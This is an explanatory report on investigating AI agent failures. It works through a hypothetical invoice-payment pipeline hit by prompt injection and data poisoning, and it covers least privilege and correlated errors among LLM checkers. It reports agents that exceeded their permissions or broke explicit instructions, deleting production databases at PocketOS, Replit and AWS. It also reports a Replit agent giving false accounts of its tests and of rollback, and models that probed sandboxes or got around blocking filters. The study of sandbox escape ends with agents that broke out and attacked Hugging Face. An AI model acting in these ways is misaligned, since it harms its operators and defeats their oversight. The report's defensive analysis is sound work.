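Restoring the previous version works best on ordinary code. With a language model, the failure may stop even though the newer version has no identifiable defect. Anthropic returned to the moment when its research model, having lost its target, turned to neighbouring machines, and let other Claude models choose the next action. Claude Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, while the later Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 almost never did. (Anthropic cautions that one action in another model's run may not be typical of a model.)

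Repairing the environment can show how much of a failure the agent inherited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of coding agents that had to fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, and 36.5% when they worked with the code as earlier fixes had left it.

Clarifying the instruction tests whether the agent misunderstood what it was allowed to do. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes tests in which agents received reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Having GPT-5.4 mini reason longer raised the share of correct responses only from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, and the paper concludes that agents need to be told that doing nothing is a valid outcome. If the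 payer agent stops sending doubtful payments once its instructions allow it to leave an invoice unpaid, it may have thought it had to pay.

Varying the chance of detection is the hardest test to interpret. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. This suggests that the model held something back from the operators, although Anthropic does not consider the effect large. An agent may also have an innocent reason to act more freely without supervision. In the study of the funding email, Singh and colleagues considered whether the model warned investors because it believed no person would catch the problem. They call this belief an enabling factor, a condition that leads a model to act on a concern it already has.

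### Which tests to run first

Suppose the company estimates from past incidents that the probability is 50% for a component bug, 20% for adversarial action, 25% for an unexpected input and 5% for a knowing violation. These are its *priors*, the probabilities it assigns before running the tests.

The company should start with the unchanged replay, because every other test needs a baseline. If the failure is rare, ten correct payments after a change are almost no evidence that the change made a difference. The company also has to repeat the replay, because a hosted model's output can vary even at temperature 0. Shah attributes this to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way servers process requests in batches.

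Removing the suspect text is a good second test because it only requires editing a document and it divides the explanations into two groups that are about equally likely. The failure should stop if the cause was hostile text or an unusual email, which have a combined prior of 45%, and should usually continue otherwise.

If the failure continues, the next test is to restore the previous version, because a bug is then the most likely explanation. Repairing the environment and clarifying the instruction take more preparation. Varying the chance of detection can usually wait. Under these priors, even a perfect version of that test would be negative 95% of the time. The probabilities would then be about 53% for a bug, 21% for an attack and 26% for an unexpected input. The records can justify a different order. For example, if an engineer updated the reader agent the night before, the company should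 restore the previous version first.

Removing a paragraph also shortens the text the model reads, which may itself change the output. The investigator should therefore also run replays that replace the paragraph with neutral text of the same length. In Anthropic's replays of its research model, the model backed away from a real company in only 5.5% of unaltered replays, but in 14% when researchers started its reasoning with a neutral statement and in 100% when the statement declared the situation real. The effect of that declaration should therefore be measured against 14%, not 5.5%.

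Pakhomov and Nijkamp also list tests that keep the suspect text. The investigator can insert the paragraph into a run that paid correctly, to see whether it is enough to misdirect a payment. The investigator can also keep the wording and change only the apparent source, for example from an email to a message from an accountant. In one experiment they cite, the rate at which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim changed by 23 to 93 percentage points when the same claim came from a different source. If the payer agent obeys an outsider's email as readily as its own accountant, the company has found an enabling condition.

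If a test doesn't change the agent's behavior, that is weaker evidence against the explanation than it appears, because the investigator may have removed the paragraph but left the same account number in an attachment. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists incomplete changes among the common errors in such tests, along with changes that accidentally alter something else. It recommends giving little weight to a failed prediction unless there is good reason to think the test would have worked.

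### The payment example in numbers

The unaltered run sends the 48,000 euros to the wrong account in all ten replays. When the investigator removes one paragraph from an email that the reader agent had processed, the money goes to the right account in all ten. It also goes to the right account in all ten when neutral text replaces the paragraph.

To update the priors, the investigator estimates how likely this result would be under each explanation. These estimates are called *likelihoods*. Here they are 0.10 for a bug, 0.90 for adversarial action, 0.60 for an unexpected input and 0.05 for a knowing violation. The figure for a bug is above zero because a faulty reader agent might fail only on emails with a certain layout. The unexpected input has a high figure because a genuine paragraph about a merger could also have misled the agent. The investigator multiplies each prior by its likelihood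 and divides by the total of the products:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component bug | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0500 | 13% |
| Adversarial action | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.1800 | 47% |
| Unexpected input | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 | 39% |
| Knowing violation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.3825 | 100% |

A bug has gone from the leading explanation to an unlikely one, but the result hardly separates an attack from an honest surprise. The investigator therefore reads the paragraph. It is addressed to the software, and tells any system that processes invoices to use a new account. Few people write to a supplier's customer in this way without wanting to manipulate its software. The likelihoods of this finding, given the first result, are 0.02, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.02:

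| Explanation | Product so far | Likelihood | New product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component bug | 0.0500 | 0.02 | 0.00100 | 1% |
| Adversarial action | 0.1800 | 0.70 | 0.12600 | 94% |
| Unexpected input | 0.1500 | 0.05 | 0.00750 | 6% |
| Knowing violation | 0.0025 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | Under 0.1% |
| Total | 0.3825 | | 0.13455 | 100% |

(The rounded percentages add up to slightly more than 100.) The investigator estimates the second likelihood given the first result because both findings concern the same paragraph. Ignoring the first result could count some of the evidence twice.

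Different priors lead to different results. In the last two rows of the next table, one prior changes and the other three keep their original proportions to one another.

| Priors | Bug | Adversary | Unexpected input | Knowing violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1% | 94% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| All four at 25% | Under 1% | 95% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Adversary at 2% | 5% | 55% | 40% | Under 1% |
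| Knowing violation at 30% | 1% | 93% | 6% | Under 1% |

The conclusion is sensitive mainly to how common attacks are. The odds of an attack against an unexpected input are the ratio of the priors multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods for each finding:

(0.20 / 0.25) × (0.90 / 0.60) × (0.70 / 0.05) = 0.8 × 1.5 × 14 = 16.8

Most of the shift comes from the factor of 14, which assumes that an honest email would rarely contain text written for software. That may become less true as suppliers start using their own agents. If the investigator raised the probability of such text in an honest email from 0.05 to 0.20, the probability of an attack would fall from 94% to 80%.

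### What the calculation hides

The calculation treats the four explanations as mutually exclusive, but real causes can combine. The result of under 0.1% applies only to a knowing violation without an attack. The payer agent may have recognised the paragraph as hostile and obeyed it anyway, as Copilot may have done in EchoLeak, and the 94% includes this possibility. The 0.1% therefore does not rule out a knowing violation by the model. It is safer to assess separately whether each explanation contributed.

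Ezell and colleagues treat an agent's errors of observation, understanding and decision-making as the immediate causes of an incident, and trace those errors back to the agent's design and circumstances. In the payment example, an outsider wrote the paragraph, a weak filter let it through, and the agent misjudged it.

The true explanation may also be missing from the list. For example, an accountant may have told the agent to follow any payment instructions in suppliers' emails. The agent would then have done what the company asked, and the mistake would be the company's. Suppose the investigator gives "something else" a prior of 5% and a likelihood of 0.5 for each finding, and reduces the other priors in proportion. The probability of an attack falls to 85%, and the probability of "something else" rises to 9%. The 0.5 is only a guess, because nobody can say what an unnamed explanation predicts.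 The entry is still useful as a reminder to look for other causes when every listed explanation fits the evidence badly.

### Attack text in a harmless file

An employee wrote a sample attack into a file to test the company's filters and left the file in a shared folder. Months later, the reader agent opens the file while looking for an invoice and follows the instructions in the sample. The payer agent then sends money to the account listed there, which is real.

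The text looks like an attack, but nobody put it there to cause harm, so the initiating cause is an unexpected input. The calculation above would wrongly favour an attack, because removing the text would stop the failure and the text addresses the software. To correct this, the investigator needs the file's history. Suppose that history, including the employee's test plan, is 100 times as likely under an unexpected input as under an attack. The odds then change from about 17 to 1 in favour of an attack to about 6 to 1 against.

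If an intruder had copied the same file into the folder to divert a payment, the explanation would have been adversarial action, although the transcript might look identical. Deleting the file is not enough in either case, because the agent followed text that had no authority over it, and an attacker who could write to the folder could exploit the same weakness. When the company's own employee left the file there, however, the company has no attacker to look for.

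### Poisoned training data

Suppose a contractor who prepares training data for the reader agent adds examples that teach it to replace one supplier's account number. The retrained agent then miscopies the number from that supplier's ordinary invoices. This is a component bug, and it is also adversarial action because the contractor caused it deliberately.

The tests would mostly point to the bug. The failure would recur, the invoice would contain no suspect text to remove, and restoring the earlier model would end the problem. A company that ended its investigation there might hire the same contractor to retrain the agent.

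To find the attack, an investigator has to examine the training as well as the run. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that inspects the training data, questions the model as it was before and after training, and assigns a risk level to the fine-tuning job.

Tracing a behaviour to particular data does not prove sabotage. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* examines a harmful behaviour that emerged without deliberate poisoning in OLMo 2, a family of language models, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Researchers ranked the training examples with several methods, then retrained the model after either removing the top 30,000 or swapping which answer was preferred in them. They compared the results with a model retrained on the original data. An investigator could use the same approach to look for the contractor's examples, but would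 need other evidence of intent, such as who added them and who owns the account they favour.

The report should name adversarial action as the initiating cause and the learned defect as the means. The company then has a reason to retrain the agent on clean data and to check any other model that used the contractor's work.

### A broken tool and a knowing violation

The company's list of confirmed suppliers goes offline on the day an invoice falls due. The payer agent has instructions to pay only accounts on the list. It writes that the company would not allow an unconfirmed payment, then pays anyway to meet the deadline.

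This failure required both the missing list and the agent's decision to go ahead. If the list had been available, the agent would have had no reason to exceed its limit that day. Even without the list, the agent could have respected the limit, and the result would have been a late invoice rather than a trust failure. An investigator who tested only the list would find that restoring it prevented the failure, and might never examine the agent's behaviour.

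The investigator should therefore restore the list and give the agent a different obstacle, such as an approval service that does not respond. If the agent exceeds its remit again, the tendency is not limited to one broken tool. Models vary greatly in how often they overstep. Anthropic gave several models coding and data tasks that they could not finish without probing or crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

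Another useful test would be to add an instruction to wait whenever the list is offline. A similar clarification ended Gemini 3 Pro's disobedience, but the payer agent's written remark makes a simple misunderstanding less likely here.

Anthropic reached a similarly mixed finding about its own security incidents. It called a configuration error the proximate cause and wrote that the error had exposed a second failure in the models' behaviour. The finding in the payment case should likewise name both an unexpected input and a knowing violation. If a coding error took the list offline, the finding should also name that component bug.

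### Acting before the cause is known

The company cannot hold every invoice until the investigation ends. Once it has suspended the credential and copied the short-lived records, it should compare the harm each possible mistake would cause.

| The company assumes | It would probably | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Component bug | Restore the old version and resume payments | An attacker can try again, or the model may cross another limit |
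| Adversarial action | Hold payments to new accounts and look for the attacker | Honest suppliers wait, while a bug goes unrepaired |
| Unexpected input | Add a rule for that kind of email and resume payments | An attacker can reword the email |
| Knowing violation | Withdraw the model from all work with authority | It pays for a new model that the same email might fool |

Acting against an attack can be worthwhile even when an attack is not the most likely explanation. After the first test, the probability of an attack was 47%. Suppose that holding all payments to new accounts for a week would cost 5,000 euros in delays. Suppose also that, if there is an attacker, the company has a 50% chance of losing another 48,000 euros that week without the hold. The expected loss from resuming payments is then 0.47 × 0.50 × 48,000, or about 11,300 euros. The hold is worth its cost whenever the probability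 of an attack is above about 21%. It may be worthwhile at a lower probability too, because it would also catch some payments that a bug had misdirected.

The same reasoning can justify a precaution against a knowing violation even when its probability is below 1%. Suppose the payer agent can reach an account that holds two million euros, and one knowing violation in ten would empty it. The first test left a 0.65% probability of a knowing violation, so the expected loss is about 1,300 euros. That would justify a temporary limit on the agent's payments that costs 500 euros, but not replacing the model for 50,000 euros.

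*If we had a misalignment warning shot* also argues that a company has many options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. The company could monitor the agent more strictly, even if that makes it less useful, or give its safety team more staff and computing power. How well an easily added safeguard works depends on the model's tendencies. When Anthropic replayed its incidents with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, but Mythos 5 often tried to get around it. The replays were limited, and Mythos 5's attempts were fairly simple.

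### When "undetermined" is the right finding

"Undetermined" is the right finding when the remaining explanations predict the same results in every test the investigator can still run. If the company has deleted the email and kept only the reader agent's summary, the investigator may know that a message changed the account number but not whether the message was fraudulent. "Undetermined" is also right when the answer depends on priors that informed people could reasonably dispute. With a 2% prior for an attack, the payment example ended at 55% against 40%, which is too close to support a firm label.

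Better records will not settle every case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite research that identifies the unpredictability of models' decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstructing what an agent did. Investigators may also agree on the records but disagree about what they mean. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give its account of its reasoning. *Model Incrimination* relies on agreement between independent experiments because nobody can observe a model's motive directly. If the experiments' results conflict, or a shared weakness could explain them all, it is too early to label the failure with confidence.

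An investigator can leave one question open and still settle others. In the payment example, the investigator could report that the paragraph caused the transfer, that its author was probably an attacker, and that the evidence does not establish whether the payer agent recognised the attack. The investigator should also name the record or test that might resolve this, such as the agent's full reasoning if the model's provider still has it. The company can meanwhile choose repairs that work under each remaining explanation. Calling the supplier on a known number before paying a new account would have stopped this payment whether or not the agent recognised the attack.

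## Excessive grants, weak verification and correlated failures

One fault could cost the company 48,000 euros only because no later step in the pipeline stopped the payment. The payer agent may have been able to pay accounts it had no reason to pay, or several checks may have missed the payment for the same reason.

### Least privilege

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is the principle of *least privilege*. Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even to a component that nobody suspects of bad intent. They also gave a reason that matters to investigators: when someone misuses a privilege, fewer programs could have done it, and there are fewer to examine. A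 shared key loses this advantage. (One also figures in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026.)

The principle was easier to apply to the programs of 1975. A payroll program took the same steps every month, so its author could list the files it needed. Designers cannot list everything an agent might usefully do, because it chooses its steps as it works. The easy solution is to give the agent all the permissions of the employee who runs it, usually far more than any one task needs.

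### Needed, reachable and used

To find out whether a grant was excessive, an investigator can compare what the component needed for its task, what it could reach and what it actually used. For the payer agent on the day of the wrong payment, the comparison might look like this:

| Authority | Needed | Reachable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice entries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay confirmed suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
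| Pay any other account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draw on the reserve account | No | Yes | No |
| Ask an accountant about a doubtful invoice | Yes | No | No |

The grant in the third row made the loss possible, because the agent used this authority to send the money and did not need it for its work. The agent's access to the reserve account played no part in this loss, but the company should remove it before it contributes to another. The grant in the last row was too small, because an agent that cannot ask about a doubtful invoice can only pay it or leave it unpaid.

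Tool logs show what the agent used, and the principal's request is the best evidence of what it needed. What the agent could access is harder to establish because design documents describe the pipeline as planned. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools, subagents and data sources while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. The investigator therefore has to reconstruct the permissions in force at the time of the failure.

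An agent's reach also includes credentials that nobody meant to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. Instead of asking for help, it found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete a storage volume. The business was in crisis for 30 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the token as broadly scoped. An investigator who listed only the permissions PocketOS deliberately gave the agent would probably have missed this token.

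An agent's past use of its permissions is a poor guide to which ones it needs. If the payer agent made no refunds last month, the company might withdraw its permission to make them, then find that it has to return customers' deposits in December. It is better to start from the tasks the agent has to perform over a year, and to grant rarely needed permissions only when a task requires them.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

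When one agent passes work to another, the second needs only enough authority for its part of the job. If *A*ₙ is the authority of one link in the chain and *T*ₙ₊₁ is what the next task requires, the next link's authority should satisfy:

*A*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₙ ∩ *T*ₙ₊₁

The next agent should receive only the permissions that its delegator holds and its own task needs. The first condition is the containment rule from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*. A pipeline can meet this rule and still give every agent a full copy of the finance director's permissions, so the second condition is needed to reduce authority as it is delegated.

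| Link | Whom it may pay | Limit | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Anyone | 500,000 euros per payment | On leaving the job |
| Payer agent | Confirmed suppliers | 50,000 euros per payment | After 90 days |
| Subagent for one invoice | One supplier, at its confirmed account | 48,000 euros, once | At the end of the day |

An attacker who takes control of the subagent in this chain can, at worst, use its grant to pay the right supplier too early or for the wrong goods. If the subagent had a copy of the director's permissions instead, the attacker could repeatedly send half a million euros to a stranger.

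Narrow grants can combine into a broad one. Suppose one subagent may add suppliers to the confirmed list and another may pay anyone on it. Neither can divert money alone, but an attacker could do so with a forged email that fools both. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended mechanisms that need two keys instead of one, but a second key helps only if the same email cannot fool both keyholders.

A limit is also lost if the service at the end of the chain cannot check it. In the payment example, the bank checks the key but not whether the payment is for the one invoice assigned to the subagent. The company therefore has to enforce the limit in software that the agent cannot change, or use credentials that carry their own limits, as Hardy proposed for the confused deputy. An investigator can compare the authority received at each link in the chain with the authority needed there. The first link that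 received more than it needed is a good place for a repair, even if the agent there did nothing wrong.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had interrupted a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

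Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it acts.

Both sides accept that there was an interruption and that the engineer's permissions were too broad or subject to unusually few checks. They disagree about which fact to call the cause. The excessive grant was an enabling condition, since with a narrower role Kiro could still have ordered the deletion, but AWS would have refused it. Amazon's explanation can therefore be correct about why the deletion succeeded without explaining why Kiro chose it.

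Amazon argued that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual action. This is a fair description of the role, which would have been dangerous whoever used it. But an engineer with the same role would not necessarily have deleted a live environment to make the change. An investigator could test this by restoring a copy of the environment and giving the same task to Kiro many times, then to other tools and to engineers.

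The two readings lead to different repairs. If the press account is right about the agent's judgement, correcting one role leaves a tool that may delete any environment it legitimately has permission to delete. Replacing Kiro would not fix the problem if Amazon is right that the agent's involvement was a coincidence, because the next engineer or script to use the role would have the same excessive permissions.

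The log of what the engineer approved would help most, because neither account settles whether the engineer approved the deletion itself. If Kiro showed the engineer its plan to delete the environment and the engineer agreed, the agent may have done what its principal authorized, and the mistake was the engineer's. If the engineer had turned off approval requests in advance, nobody judged the deletion before it happened.

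Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Decoder describes this as hard to reconcile with a simple user error, though companies often tighten access after such errors too. The review is useful either way, because a second person might catch a bad plan from an agent or an engineer.

The Financial Times also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere within Amazon.

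A similar argument followed in March, after a series of crashes on Amazon's retail website, with four serious incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document had cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was gone before the meeting the document was for. Amazon replied that only one recent incident had involved AI tools, and that its systems had allowed a user error "to have broader impact than it should have". That wording again describes an enabling condition. An investigator would want the earlier draft of the document and the reason it was changed.

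### Checking the report and checking the world

Narrow grants do not stop an agent from doing harm with authority it needs, so the company also has to verify what agents do. A check can examine either the agent's report or the state of the world, and checking the report is much weaker than it looks.

| The agent's statement | Check of the report | Check of the world |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the supplier's account" | Compare it with the reader agent's summary | Call the supplier on a known number |
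| "I paid the invoice" | Find "accepted" in the transcript | Ask the bank which account received the money |
| "The code passes its tests" | Read the agent's test summary | Run the tests on a separate machine |
| "The data cannot be restored" | Ask the agent again | Try a restore on a copy |

If the checker model only compares the payer agent's account number with the reader agent's, it can confirm that the numbers match but not that they are correct. To check whether the number is correct, it needs a source that the reader agent cannot alter and that did not get its information from the reader agent.

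Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours building an application with an AI agent from Replit. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Lemkin complained on the eighth day that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and lying about a test of the code. In July 2025, the agent then deleted the production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies.

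The agent could do this because the application used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze existed only as an instruction. SaaStr writes that it repeated the instruction, eleven times in capital letters, and that Replit offered no way to enforce it. Withdrawing the agent's write access would have enforced the freeze without relying on the agent to obey.

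Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. That was wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, already stated that a rollback covers database changes. Anyone who had read it or tried a restore could have contradicted the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim and would do so next time.

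Whether the agent lied is a separate question. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which would make its statement about rollback an honest mistake. The deletion looks more like a knowing violation. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission, broken explicit instructions and panicked when database queries came back empty. But it gave this account afterwards, in reply to an angry user, so the transcript from just before the deletion would be better evidence. To judge whether the agent lied about the test results, an investigator would look for a failing result that it had received before it reported success.

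According to SaaStr, Replit announced changes within 72 hours. The company separated development from production databases, improved its rollback system, gave the agent access to internal documentation and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while a published application uses the production one.

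Separating the databases is the strongest of these repairs because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions again. Better documentation should prevent the same false statement about rollback, but not others. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode amounts to a real code freeze. None of the changes on its list requires anyone but the agent to confirm that the tests passed.

### Safeguards that fail together

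A company that distrusts one check may add a second. If each check misses 10% of wrong payments and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of wrong payments.

Now suppose that 30% of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as an outdated list of suppliers that both consult. The shared cause then makes both checks miss 3% of wrong payments. Each check misses another 7% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide only by chance. The joint miss rate is:

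0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%

This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. The second check still helps, but three and a half times as many wrong payments get through as the company expected. How many get through depends heavily on how much the checks have in common.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both checks miss |
|---|---|
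| None | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10.0% |

Reducing a shared weakness can achieve more than adding a safeguard. A third check that consults the same list reduces the rate only to 0.03 + 0.07³, or about 3.0%, and more checks of this kind cannot bring it below 3%. If the company instead keeps two checks and halves the shared part, the rate falls to 0.015 + 0.085², or about 2.2%.

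Backups can share a weakness with the data they protect. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in a single call. Copies in a separate account that the agent's token could not reach would have survived.

A well-known experiment contradicted the idea that independent work produces independent errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs had to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

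Across a million test cases, six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one in a thousand. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and different mistakes also caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The experiment used one problem and mostly students, so its exact numbers do not apply elsewhere. It shows that keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently when they all find the same parts of a problem hard.

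### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did, since developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

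When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. A company that buys its checker from a different vendor may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

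Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. In the payment pipeline, a checker might similarly approve a misread invoice because it picks the same wrong account number as the reader agent when the page shows two.

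Groups of judges have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each item was the majority view of 100 people. To measure how many independent judges the group was worth, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

*n*(effective) = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

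Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the group was worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

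Ambiguity in the items is unlikely to explain the whole effect, although people disagree about many of them and an "error" may be a reasonable minority view. Kohli found that an item's difficulty, measured by disagreement among the annotators, explained only a small part of the group's shortfall. The effective number was also about two on a different task where the judges were 93% accurate.

Kohli's judges, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest models, but later work gives little reason to expect newer ones to be independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found substantial correlation among both open and frontier models in September. Their ten main judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, one appeared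 significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

In the payment example, if two checks each miss 10% of wrong payments and their errors have correlation *φ*, a fraction 0.01 + 0.09*φ* of wrong payments get past both. Correlations of 0.21 and 0.391 give 2.9% and 4.5%, on either side of the 3.5% worked out above. These figures are only illustrative, because the correlations come from other tasks.

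A different kind of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more effort, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. The paper covers only two decision models and does not establish whether the shared errors come from similar training, literal reading of the rules or disagreement among the human raters.

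### Finding the shared weakness

When several safeguards fail in one incident, the investigator can list what each one relied on: its model, inputs, reference data, credential and maintainers. Anything that appears under more than one safeguard is a possible common cause. If the reader agent and the checker model work from the same scanned page, a bad scan can mislead both, however different the models are. The investigator can test this by replaying the incident with the checker given the original document.

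The company can also measure how often its checks fail together. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate the judges' accuracy and find their shared mistakes. Suppose the company disconnects the bank and runs 200 payments with known wrong accounts through both checks. If each check misses 20 and the misses are independent, about two should coincide. If seven coincide, the joint miss rate is 3.5%, and independent checks would produce seven or more shared misses well under 1% of the time. Those seven payments are also the best evidence of what weakness the checks share. The test's value depends on its examples, which should include forged invoices as well as misread ones.

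### When the safeguards are worth their cost

A pipeline that stops to ask for each permission loses much of its purpose. Nolan reports that some programmers let agents work with fewer confirmations to save time. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, did so while using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation failed to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete, and it erased the live system along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support and wrote that he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

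Skipping checks also saves less time than it seems to. Nolan cites a 2025 Fastly survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output had used up most of the time they had saved. Only 17% of junior engineers said the same, perhaps because they notice fewer faults. The survey covers everyday coding and does not measure how much time an extra approval takes or what it prevents.

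Some checks are a waste of money. In Kohli's study, five judges supplied 90% of the full group's independence, and the last four added the equivalent of about a fifth of a vote. The best single judge did about as well as the group on one set of questions and better on two others. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the loss caused by correlation.

Suppose the company makes 10,000 payments a year and, without checks, would send ten of them, averaging 10,000 euros each, to the wrong accounts. That puts 100,000 euros a year at risk. Suppose also that each model used as a check misses 10% of wrong payments, that 30% of those misses have a common cause, and that a telephone call misses 10% independently.

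| Checks in place | Wrong payments missed | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 10% | 10,000 euros |
| Two similar models | 3.5% | 3,500 euros |
| Three similar models | 3.0% | 3,000 euros |
| Two similar models and a telephone call | 0.35% | 350 euros |

The second model saves about 6,500 euros a year, so it is worth up to 65 cents per payment. The third saves less than 500 euros and is worth less than five cents. The call is expensive at 5 euros, but the company needs to make it only when an account is new. With 300 new accounts a year, it would spend 1,500 euros to save about 3,100. If the average wrong payment were 1,000 euros instead of 10,000, the calls would cost more than they saved.

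The same reasoning favours strict controls on actions that are hard to undo and lighter ones elsewhere. Amazon's new rule requires peer review for production access, but not for every change an engineer makes. Replit's separation of databases restricts the user little, because the agent can still experiment freely on the development copy. Both companies judged these changes worthwhile after embarrassing incidents, but neither has published figures to show that they were.

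Tight grants also carry a risk, because each refusal gives an agent another occasion to look for a way around it. The deletion at PocketOS, for example, began with a credential that did not work. A narrow grant is therefore safer when the agent can quickly ask a person for more access and cannot reach a forgotten token that would let it avoid asking.

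## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI had deliberately given few permissions to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents used this service first to exchange messages and then to escape the sandboxes.

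The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specified weakness and bring back a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

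### From the first messages to the outage

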